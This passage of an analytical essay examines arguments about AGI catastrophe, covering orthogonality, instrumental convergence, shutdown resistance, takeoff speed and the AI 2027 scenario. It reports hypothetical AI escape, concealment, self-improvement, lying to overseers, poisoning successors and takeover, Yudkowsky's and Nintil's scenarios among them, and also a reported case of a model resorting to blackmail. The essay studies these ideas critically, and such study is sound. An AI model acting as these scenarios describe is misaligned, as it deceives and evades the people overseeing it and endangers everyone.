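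The researcher Ben Garfinkel made a broader criticism in 2019, which Nintil quotes. Garfinkel said the classic arguments relied on "fuzzy, abstract concepts" like optimisation power, general intelligence and goals, and on toy thought experiments like the paperclip maker. He thought these had some force but was unsure how much weight to give them as evidence.

A chess program has the goal of checkmate, but it doesn't follow that the program would try to stop someone from switching it off. An argument that moves from having a goal in this sense to resisting shutdown needs a further step, and because the word "goal" is vague, readers may not notice when that step is left out.

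Garfinkel also found it hard to turn the toy scenarios into anything recognisably plausible, because they tended to involve massive jumps in the abilities of a single system. He warned that he was not a technical researcher but said some technical researchers shared his concerns.

Part of Garfinkel's complaint is now out of date. He said that most of the writing came before deep learning, but the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares is about deep learning systems. Reason's review of that book, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, still objects that it offers "a daisy chain of thought experiments" instead of the extraordinary evidence it needs. Garfinkel also criticised the sceptics for rarely setting out their disagreements point by point. Six years later, Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any scholarly publications that did so.

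### What would count against the claim?

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. The claim that some route to catastrophe exists is hard to falsify, because even after a hundred routes have been ruled out, another might exist. A catastrophe would prove the claim, but perhaps nobody would survive to learn from it. In *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, a critic complains that whenever someone rules out one route to extinction, "a new one will pop up".

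*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, written by three people who run an AI company, makes a more careful version of this charge. It asks Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory of how training shapes an AI's motives that makes testable predictions about existing systems. Without such predictions, it considers their case closer to theology than to science. It agrees that asking them to produce a hostile superintelligence would be unreasonable.

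Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of existing systems, such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, is just what one would expect if training gives AIs alien drives. The critics reply that blackmail is thoroughly human. If the same behaviour fits both theories, it can't help anyone choose between them. To make it useful evidence, each side would have to say in advance which behaviour it doesn't expect.

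The critics' argument about friendly behaviour is weaker. They compare the fear that a helpful AI is hiding its real motives to the fear that a colleague's homemade cookies are poisoned. They say both are logically possible but implausible without specific evidence. But people trust a colleague's cookies partly because they have eaten homemade cookies for years and know how rarely anyone poisons them. They have no such experience with machines more capable than themselves. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to how likely hidden motives are, though that doesn't make them likely.

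A claim that nobody can test today may still be true. *When is unfalsifiable implies false incorrect* gives the example that too much sugar is bad for people, which would have been hard to test in a society whose only sweet food was fruit. The discussion admits that this example is rather artificial. The lack of a test is a better argument against confidence in a claim than against its truth. It therefore counts less against "Superintelligence might kill everyone" than against a book title that makes the claim without "might".

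### Andreessen against Yudkowsky

Some people who disagree about AI also disagree about whether evidence can settle the argument. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) studied the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. They had language models break each argument into premises, including some the speaker left unstated, then pair optimists with pessimists and look for conflicts between them. A conflict counts as a root if it doesn't depend on any other, so settling it would also remove the conflicts that follow from it. A September 2026 revision compares 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk and classes 7,526 of them as real disagreements.

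One pair is Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Andreessen argued that the case for existential risk has no testable hypothesis. He also called it contradictory, because it imagines an AI that can destroy the world yet is so limited that a bug in its code or blind obedience to a rule could make it go wrong.

In a separate episode, Yudkowsky described a scenario in which companies train AI on computers connected to the internet. A system that can read code and find security flaws escapes on its own, because asking a human for help would be slow and might raise the alarm. It hides its escape and reaches computers that people watch less closely, where it improves itself until it is smart enough to kill everyone.

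Truong and colleagues trace the two men's disagreement to whether the argument has testable content and whether the escape mechanism is coherent. The men disagree about how likely an AI is to kill everyone because they disagree about the second question. Part of their apparent disagreement about the future is therefore about what counts as evidence.

Andreessen's charge that the story contradicts itself is weaker than his charge that it can't be tested, because a bug in a system's goal needn't make it worse at planning. On testability, Yudkowsky is right about the earlier steps, since researchers can check whether a model finds security flaws, deceives its operators or copies itself to another machine. Andreessen is right about what follows. The story ends with an AI "smart enough to kill everyone", and Yudkowsky doesn't say what it would do next, which is the stage Nintil found missing.

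This pair is unusual in the study, where most disputes over existential risk were about causes and forecasts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy disagreed partly over whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, and whether good AIs could stop rogue ones. The method is also limited because the speakers in a pair were talking to Fridman, not to each other, and language models filled in several of Andreessen's premises. But Truong and colleagues find little sign that the two sides want different things, so better evidence about causes could in principle bring them closer.

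### Naming the moves

Some writers have answered these complaints by supplying more of the missing argument. Nintil argues that an AGI's plan is foreseeable in outline, even if its reasoning would seem alien. The AGI would at least try to gain resources and protect itself. At first it could act only by sending requests over the internet, so it would probably resort to hacking, bribery and impersonation. Later it would need a way to give orders to people, and perhaps to build robots.

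To show that this doesn't depend on science fiction, Nintil rules out nanotechnology beyond what living things already do, rapid self-improvement, and powers of manipulation greater than those of the best human con artist. The AGI keeps only its speed, memory and skill at planning. Such a system might do any mental task a person can do, a hundred times faster. Its surroundings matter as much as its abilities. In a small data centre in the Amazon jungle, it could do nothing of interest, but it could do a lot in a society that rents out computing power to near-strangers and does much of its business by video call.

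The essay achieves this clarity by making a large assumption, that someone has told the AGI to make the Earth uninhabitable. It therefore covers the third stage of the argument but not the second. Still, a sceptic can examine the items on its list. Banks can study how well an AI impersonates a customer, and security teams can measure how well it hacks.

Another approach is to describe the steps so broadly that each one covers many routes. In the LessWrong discussion of *the unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, someone answers the critic by citing a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that sets out the argument as a series of explicit premises. A premise such as "the AI gains power over people" covers bribery as well as hacking, so ruling out one route doesn't refute it. A reader can still reject one premise without disputing the others.

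### When a route is necessary

An argument for concern does not have to name a route to catastrophe. Bengio admits that nobody has a quantitative model of how AI, science and politics will develop together. He argues that the danger still deserves attention, because companies are trying to build machines smarter than people and nobody knows how to make sure those machines will behave as intended. With so much at stake, he wants strong evidence from anyone who says there is nothing to worry about.

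Critics compare this to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss justifies acting on even a minute probability. Bengio replies that the probability isn't minute, citing a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. He calls such figures expert intuition, and thinks they are an important signal but not enough on their own to decide policy. That seems about right, since the estimates aren't based on a specific route to catastrophe or a track record of similar predictions.

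Designing a safeguard requires more detail, but rarely a full scenario. Protecting the file that contains a model blocks every scenario that starts with its theft, whatever the thief or the AI planned to do next. Bengio recommends several layers of protection that together cover many scenarios, but the designer of each layer still has to know what it is meant to stop. A test also has to be specific, because both sides must agree beforehand on a result that would count against the claim.

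Forecasters can estimate a probability without knowing the route when there is a long record of similar cases, as there is in chess. AGI has no such record, so the usual alternative is to name the steps and estimate how likely each one is. Having an estimate matters most for the proposals with the largest downsides. An international halt to AI research, which Yudkowsky and Soares want, would delay any benefits of the technology. To judge whether a halt is worth that delay, governments would need some idea of how likely the catastrophe is, which they can't get from the chess argument.

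## Do the general arguments hold for every kind of AGI?

The chess argument depends on instrumental convergence, and the wider case for catastrophe also uses the orthogonality thesis. Neither claim includes any detail about how the machine works. If both claims hold for every design, it matters much less whether AGI turns out to be one agent, many agents or a set of tools.

### The two theses and the argument built on them

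The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that a system with harmless goals could still do harm. He described "drives" that would appear in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" unless designers deliberately counteracted them. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009) gives the example of a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off. The robot only has to work out that it can't win games while it is off, which doesn't require a fear of death.

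Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) derives these drives from two assumptions. One is that a rational system maximises expected utility, meaning it picks the action with the best results on average, judged by its own goals. The other is that most goals require resources.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave both theses the wording that most later writers use. The orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows minor exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long.

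According to the instrumental convergence thesis, certain intermediate aims would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five such aims: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and an agent can pursue these aims without one, just as people with very different goals file tax returns without having an urge to do so.

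Bostrom also gives exceptions. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain, so intelligence isn't always worth the resources it uses. But modest goals aren't always safe. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, if it had no other use for those resources.

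Neither thesis mentions catastrophe. To get there, one needs an argument roughly like this:

1. People will build an agent far better than they are at finding ways to reach its goals.
2. An agent that capable could have almost any final goal (orthogonality).
3. Its makers will fail to give it goals that are safe for people.
4. Almost any other goal would give it reason to gain resources, stay running and protect its goals (convergence).
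5. It will act on those reasons far enough to take away what people need to live or to govern themselves.
6. People will be unable to stop it.
7. Therefore, building it will lead to an existential catastrophe.

The second premise is about what is possible, and the third is about what will happen. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses writers on AI risk of inferring the third from the second. Even if an AGI could have almost any goal, that doesn't make every goal likely. In his own paper, Bostrom defends orthogonality only as a claim about possible minds.

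*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that intelligence and values are not separate. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. The paper therefore calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. The argument is a good reason to doubt that a trained AI's goals would be random, because training shapes what a system knows and what it pursues at the same time. But values that come with intelligence, such as a tiger's, need not be good for people.

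Whether the general arguments hold also depends on the machine's environment. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The strong version says that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment, while the weak version says only that each pairing is possible in some environment. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) gives a counterexample to the strong version. A stronger AI captures a paperclip maximiser, reads its code and offers it a deal. If the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, its captor will maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. If it refuses, the captor will destroy every paperclip it finds. The maximiser calculates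 that changing its goal will lead to more paperclips, so it accepts.

### Two meanings of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Müller and Cannon argue that the case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. The premise that a superintelligence would escape human control relies on general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities extended beyond the human level. The orthogonality thesis relies on instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. They conclude that each premise may be true in its own sense, but that the two can't be combined into a valid argument.

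Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier finds good ways to carry out an order, whereas the general decides which goals matter as the battle changes, and may choose to lose the battle to win the war. A chess program that considers only chess moves is like the soldier, and it threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it has to consider actions outside the game, such as bribing its opponent or seizing the electricity supply. It seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon to assume that a program could consider such actions but not whether winning at chess is worth killing anyone.

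Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole argument. A superintelligence could consider the idea that killing people is bad without accepting it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "bad" just means "leads to fewer wins at Go", and killing everyone leaves the number of wins unchanged, then the claim that killing everyone is bad is also false, and a very intelligent Go player would see this. Like Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, it would also judge any proposed new goal by the one it already had.

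The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a machine could not recognise that preserving ecosystems was worthier than making paperclips. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, its goal had always been to make paperclips only until something worthier came along.

This answer works only because it defines the machine as having one fixed final goal that governs every choice it makes, including the choice to keep that goal. People are not like that, and Häggström attributes our changes of goal partly to confusion about what we want. An AGI that learned from human writing might have many loosely held aims and revise them as people do. Orthogonality would still describe a possible machine, though perhaps not the kind people build.

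Häggström also leaves open the possibility that some goals are objectively better than others, and that a superintelligence might discover this and act on it. Bostrom had addressed this in 2012, arguing that a machine could be superb at planning yet lack whatever faculty makes moral truths motivating. Müller and Cannon doubt that anyone can fully understand that an act is wrong and feel no pull against it. Even if they are right, moral insight might not save us, since they also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse that position.

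Another critic finds three senses of "intelligence" in Bostrom's 2014 book. An intelligence explosion seems to require a single quantity that can grow, the six superpowers require the full range of human abilities, and the paperclip goal requires only skill at planning. An AI could improve several abilities at once, which weakens this criticism. But the criticism does show that we can't assume a real system that is intelligent in one of these senses is also intelligent in the other two. Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable planner without general intelligence could still do very significant damage.

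### Keeping options open

Suppose that an AI can shut down now or stay on and later choose one of three activities, say making paperclips, proving theorems or delivering milk. It takes whichever path leads to the outcome it prefers. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it will stay on in three cases out of four. With 99 later activities instead of three, it will stay on 99% of the time. This happens even though nobody gave it a goal of surviving, because staying on leads to more of the outcomes it might prefer.

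Now suppose that training makes some share of these AIs prefer shutting down, while the rest still have random favourites.

| Share trained to prefer shutdown | Chance of staying on, 3 activities | Chance of staying on, 99 activities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 99% |
| Half | 37.5% | 49.5% |
| Nine in ten | 7.5% | 9.9% |

Having more options can't raise the chance that an AI stays on above the share of AIs that training failed to affect. A 10% chance that a powerful AI resists shutdown would still be alarming, but it would come from the failure rate of the training, which can't be inferred from instrumental convergence.

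In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result of this kind. In their model, which Thorstad (2026) examines in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, an agent moves through a finite set of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V* is the total reward the agent can collect from s onwards if it acts as well as possible, and R is the reward for s itself, which the agent already has. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. Power is therefore the ability to do well in future under a range of possible goals. The theorems show that states with more options usually have more power, and that moving towards them is usually the best choice. "Usually" means that, of all the permitted ways to swap rewards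 among states, at least as many favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one.

Thorstad, a philosopher, objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on reshuffled versions of them. A person who prefers to help an old lady across the street could instead rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of reshuffling that person's values would favour a crime, but that is almost no evidence about what the person will do.

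Thorstad also proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things like counting sheep. In the example above, replacing shutdown with ten Dreamland states would lower the chance of staying active from 75% to about 23% (3 in 13). If this would work on real agents, the danger is easy to fix. If it wouldn't, because a sensible agent would treat all ten states as much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict the agent's behaviour.

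That objection seems right if the theorem is read as a forecast. The theorem is still informative about what to expect if training leaves an agent's goals close to random, which is a reason to find out how well training works.

### What follows from ignorance about goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow grants many of Bostrom's assumptions and examines what follows from them. Gallow imagines a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Each possible state of the world is assigned a number for how well it satisfies Sia, and Sia chooses the act with the highest expected satisfaction. If n acts are available, an act counts as convergent if Sia is more likely than 1 in n to choose it. This is a weak requirement, since a convergent act could still be unlikely.

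Gallow shows that whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each of them. If an AI wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the milk. Desires chosen at random do produce three biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards preserving one's desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

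These biases can conflict. Gallow pointed out in an online discussion that an act leading to more choices may also leave more to chance, and didn't know which bias would then be stronger. Gallow's results therefore weakly support some of Bostrom's list, but they don't support the conclusion that catastrophe is the default outcome. They also depend on how one assigns probability to different desires, which Gallow considers the part to object to. Real desires come in clusters, since someone who likes one world will usually like similar ones. If most goals in a cluster require electricity, an agent with one of those goals has a clear reason to secure it.

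Even the bias towards preserving one's desires is disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to convergence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Tarsney models an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. A position in the tree gives the agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probability distributions over those outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility. Its utilities are random in the sense that no outcome is favoured in advance, no assignment of utilities is ruled out, and the agent almost certainly cares about something.

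If one position offers everything another does and more, such an agent will more likely than not choose it. If it also expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, as extra money might, the agent will almost certainly choose it. Survival usually gives an agent more power in at least the first sense, because a surviving agent could still do nothing.

Tarsney then proves that no definition of power can rank all choices that close off some possibilities while opening others in a way that predicts what a random agent will do. Most real choices are of this kind. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One path lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's probability to a half, with a sixth for each of the others.

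| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Nobody can say which path gives an agent more useful power without knowing which kind it is. This problem mostly disappears if the agent can gain absolute power, because it could then bring about any outcome with certainty and wouldn't need to compromise. Convergence is therefore a better guide to an AI that could take over the world than to one among many powerful rivals.

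### Resisting shutdown

Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concentrates on the claim that it would be hard to build a competent agent that lets people switch it off before it causes an existential catastrophe. The usual argument is that staying on helps an agent reach many goals, so agents with those goals will probably try to avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that an agent may have many goals at once, including some that a catastrophe would ruin. Staying on might help an agent cure a disease, but it doesn't follow that the agent would stay on at the cost of its patients' lives.

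The philosopher Elliott Thornley considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or make it harder for anyone to press. He assumes, among other things, that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the button and cares only about the results. He proves that if the agent prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed, it will reliably try to keep anyone from pressing it.

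According to Thorstad, the model leaves out what happens when someone asks the agent to stop. Thorstad's dog, for example, likes to eat revolting things in the street but drops them when told to. A request also carries information. If a worried engineer asks an AI to shut down, the AI has reason to think that something terrible will happen if it continues. This reply works only if the AI trusts the engineer's judgement and also considers the outcome terrible. An AI whose goals give no weight to people would take the warning only as a sign that someone is about to interfere. Neither Thornley's theorem nor Thorstad's example establishes which kind of AI people will build.

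Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár instead base their argument on training. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that would make it behave perfectly in the situations it met during training. Those situations don't constrain its rewards elsewhere, so they can construct a new situation in which it will very probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because it implies that an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is no more likely than chance to leave an albino snake alone. Present systems generalise much better than that, though not perfectly. That leaves only the worry that catastrophes and shutdown requests are too rare in training for an agent to learn how to handle them.

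### Would AGI maximise expected utility?

Both Gallow and Tarsney assume that the agent maximises expected utility. For an act a with possible outcomes o, this is:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

An agent that maximises expected utility multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability given the act, adds up the results and chooses the act with the highest total. The philosopher Adam Bales has questioned whether we should expect AGI to behave this way. The best-known reason to expect it is that agents that don't behave this way can be exploited. Suppose a system prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap. A trader can offer it three swaps in turn that leave it with its original drink and three pence less. On this argument, which Tarsney traces to Yudkowsky, training penalises such losses, so any sufficiently optimised agent will end up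 acting as if it maximised expected utility.

Tarsney is sceptical of this and cites Bales and Thornley as critics. Bostrom himself noticed a gap in a similar argument about inconsistent beliefs. An agent that never meets a clever bookmaker, or refuses to bet, loses little from its inconsistency, and removing every inconsistency takes effort it could use elsewhere. Training would remove only the faults that put the system at a disadvantage during training.

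Cullen and colleagues, whose work Thorstad describes, deliberately trained simple agents to depart from the theory. In small grid games, the agents learned to have preferences only between histories of the same length. An expected-utility maximiser can compare any two histories, but these agents don't prefer a long life to a short one. In one illustration, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, enough time to collect both coins on the board. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, whereas one of these agents would press it about half the time. These agents have much less reason to resist shutdown, but they miss coins they could have collected in a longer game. Developers might not accept such a loss in a commercial product.

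Even if an AGI maximised expected utility, that would not tell us its goals. An AI that ranks being shut down promptly above everything else can satisfy expected utility theory. Money and computing power can also be useful to a system that doesn't fit the theory, but the theorems about random utilities don't apply directly to such a system, so its builders would have to study its behaviour. Some systems, such as a tool that answers a question and stops, may have no stable goals for a utility function to represent.

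### Useful, sought and catastrophic

Bostrom's convergence thesis holds that certain actions would help an agent and that the agent will therefore probably take them. The argument for catastrophe also requires the agent to take them to a great extent. Thorstad treats these as three separate claims, each of which needs its own support.

The first claim, that power is useful for many goals, is the easiest to defend, though partly because one can define power so that the claim must be true. Gallow notes that any ability that has no downside is worth having, including the ability to dance the Macarena. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. On most ordinary meanings of "promote", though, money and computing power would promote a wide range of goals, and they would help a person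 using AI tools as much as an AI with goals of its own.

It is harder to show that a system will seek power than that it would find power useful. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but isn't trying to become a billionaire, because Gallow values the time it would take more than the money. Some people reply that a superintelligence would have to give up little of value to gain power. But that assumes something about what it values, and the orthogonality thesis was supposed to leave its goals open. The claim that a system will seek power also requires an agent that chooses actions for their results, which not every form of AGI would be.

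The third claim is that systems will seek enough power, and harmfully enough, to cause a catastrophe. This doesn't follow from their seeking some power. Most people want some money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. An AI that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't wipe out humanity to get more tea unless it cared very little about people or valued tea enormously. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. The answer shows that a model can understand the moral objection, but it is weaker evidence of what a more powerful system would do, because a system preparing a treacherous turn would give the same answer.

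An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so obliging that any of them could choose the toppings. Each has complete power over the order, and nobody has lost any. When agents want incompatible things and won't give way, one agent's gain is at least partly another's loss. The danger is greatest from an agent that gives people little weight and has a good chance of near-total control, because it would have little to gain from compromise.

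## How does the speed of AI progress change the scenarios?

An AI's chance of gaining near-total control depends partly on how quickly it improves and whether its rivals keep up. In Bostrom's scenario, one system goes from roughly human level to superintelligence before anyone can catch up or step in. For years people could only argue about how likely this was, but they can now measure some of the relevant rates of progress.

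### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom writes the speed of a takeoff as a fraction:

dI/dt = D / R

I is the system's intelligence, and dI/dt is the rate at which it rises. D is "optimisation power", the skilled effort put into improving the system. R is "recalcitrance", the effort each further improvement takes. After the crossover in his scenario, the system supplies most of the skilled effort, so D grows as I grows. The simplest assumption is that D is proportional to I, in which case the outcome depends on R.

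If R stays constant, the equation becomes dI/dt = cI, where c is a constant. Intelligence then grows exponentially, and every doubling takes as long as the one before. If R halves each time intelligence doubles, the equation becomes dI/dt = cI², which has this solution for a system that starts at I<sub>0</sub>:

I(t) = I<sub>0</sub> / (1 − cI<sub>0</sub>t)

This goes to infinity at a finite time, t = 1/(cI<sub>0</sub>). If R instead rises in proportion to I, the extra effort and the extra difficulty cancel out, and growth is linear. The table gives the number of months required in each case if the first doubling always takes a year.

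| Intelligence, compared with the start | R constant | R falling | R rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 times | 24 | 18 | 36 |
| 8 times | 36 | 21 | 84 |
| 16 times | 48 | 22.5 | 180 |

No real machine becomes infinitely intelligent, so in the falling case something such as computing power would have to run out before month 24. The equation would then stop applying, though a great deal could happen first.

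Thorstad thinks R rises. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that the claim that self-improvement will accelerate is extraordinary and lacks sufficient evidence. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years took some 18 times as many researchers by the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s.

That example is weaker evidence against an explosion than it looks, because an explosion is possible even if ideas get harder to find. Over those four decades, the number of transistors doubled about 20 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. If the chips had done the research, and each doubling of transistors had doubled the effort, the effort would have grown much faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

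Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, as in chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic, so steady gains in points are exponential gains in a player's odds of winning. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so whether its growth looks steady or exponential depends on how it is measured.

Researchers have therefore tried to estimate the returns to AI research directly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, expresses these returns as a number, r. If AI does all the work of AI research on a fixed stock of chips, progress fades when r is below 1, continues at the same rate when r is exactly 1, and accelerates when r is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill of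 between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times faster than today within about 18 months. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited.

Speed also depends on the delay between one round of improvement and the next. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, but a few of these emerged late, so the reaction took two minutes to double. If none had been late, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI research, training causes much of the delay, since a large run can take three months or more. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though Chan and colleagues don't know how much they can improve a model this way.

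### One project or many

A fast takeoff would not necessarily leave one project ahead of the others. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in blog posts in late 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan could work.

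Hanson thought the engineer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of rapidly improving tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

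Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He put most weight on how quickly a project's output becomes an input to its next round of work. People have never been able to use the gains from science to make their brains larger or faster, whereas an AI could rewrite its own software or move to more computers. On this view, the better precedent is the arrival of human brains, which allowed humans to far surpass other animals.

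The two agreed on many of the factors that determine whether a leader pulls away. A leader does so when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and the field stays close when competitors can copy each other or need each other's products. Hanson thought that leaks of information had made farming and industry spread more evenly than earlier breakthroughs, and he expected leaks to have the same effect on AI. Developers now work hard to prevent such leaks. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

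Hanson's alternative was also fast by ordinary standards. Yudkowsky notes that Hanson had predicted a world economy with a doubling time between a month and a year. They disagreed mainly about whether the growth would happen inside one project or across the whole economy.

### Which steps need a fast, local takeoff

| | One project far ahead | Many projects close together |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | One AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage | No AI dominates at first, but people may be unable to keep up with any of them |
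| **Slow** | The leader might still win, but others have years to copy it or stop it | People have the most time, though they could still hand over control gradually |

Only the step from hidden preparation to open conquest by a single AI requires both fast progress and a large lead. Fast progress can also create the lead. If a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and its AI research becomes ten times faster, it can make as much progress in those six months as it would have made in five years at the old pace.

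Other steps in these scenarios depend on fast progress but don't require one company to be ahead of the rest. As AI does more of the research, people have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could then "poison" the development of its successors. This could happen in several companies at once.

Yampolskiy has described a scenario in which a capable system could wait for decades while people came to trust it and gave it more control, and act only when it faced little risk. This doesn't require a fast takeoff, but developers now replace their models within months, so the AI would have to pass its goals through many generations of successors or lose its chance to act. Waiting would also give people decades to learn how to inspect the AI.

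### AI 2027

The most detailed recent scenario is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems to develop their successors faster.

| Date in the story | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50% faster |
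| January 2027 | Agent-2 triples the original pace |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 surpasses the best human AI researchers and secretly works towards its own ends |
| October 2027 | News of Agent-4's misalignment leaks, and a committee decides whether to keep using it |

The story then splits. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on for fear of losing to China. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, the American and Chinese AIs strike a bargain, and robots take over the economy. In 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, researchers restrict Agent-4, discover that it has been lying, and replace it with systems whose reasoning they can read. Humanity survives, but a small group of officials and executives ends up with enormous power.

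AI 2027 bases its dates on forecasting models. To date the arrival of a superhuman coder, it extends the trend in METR's time horizons, the length of task an AI can complete half the time. It also estimates when AI will master a set of research benchmarks and adds time for the gap between benchmarks and real work. For the later milestones, it estimates how long human researchers would need to reach them and divides by the expected speed-up from AI.

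The best-known criticism came from a physicist who blogs as titotal. One version of the time-horizon model assumed that each doubling would take about 10% less time than the last, which produces the same kind of finite-time explosion as Bostrom's second case. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months. A goal ten doublings away takes 33 months. If today's AI were a thousand times worse, the goal would be 20 doublings away, but reaching it would still take only 44 months. The assumption about acceleration therefore affected the predicted date far more than the measurements of actual AI did.

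The authors conceded some errors and released a new model in December 2025. It put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old model had, mainly because they now expected less help from AI before then. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) ran the new model with the settings Kokotajlo preferred in August 2026. The median date for superintelligence was mid-2030, with a 46% chance that it would arrive before 2030.

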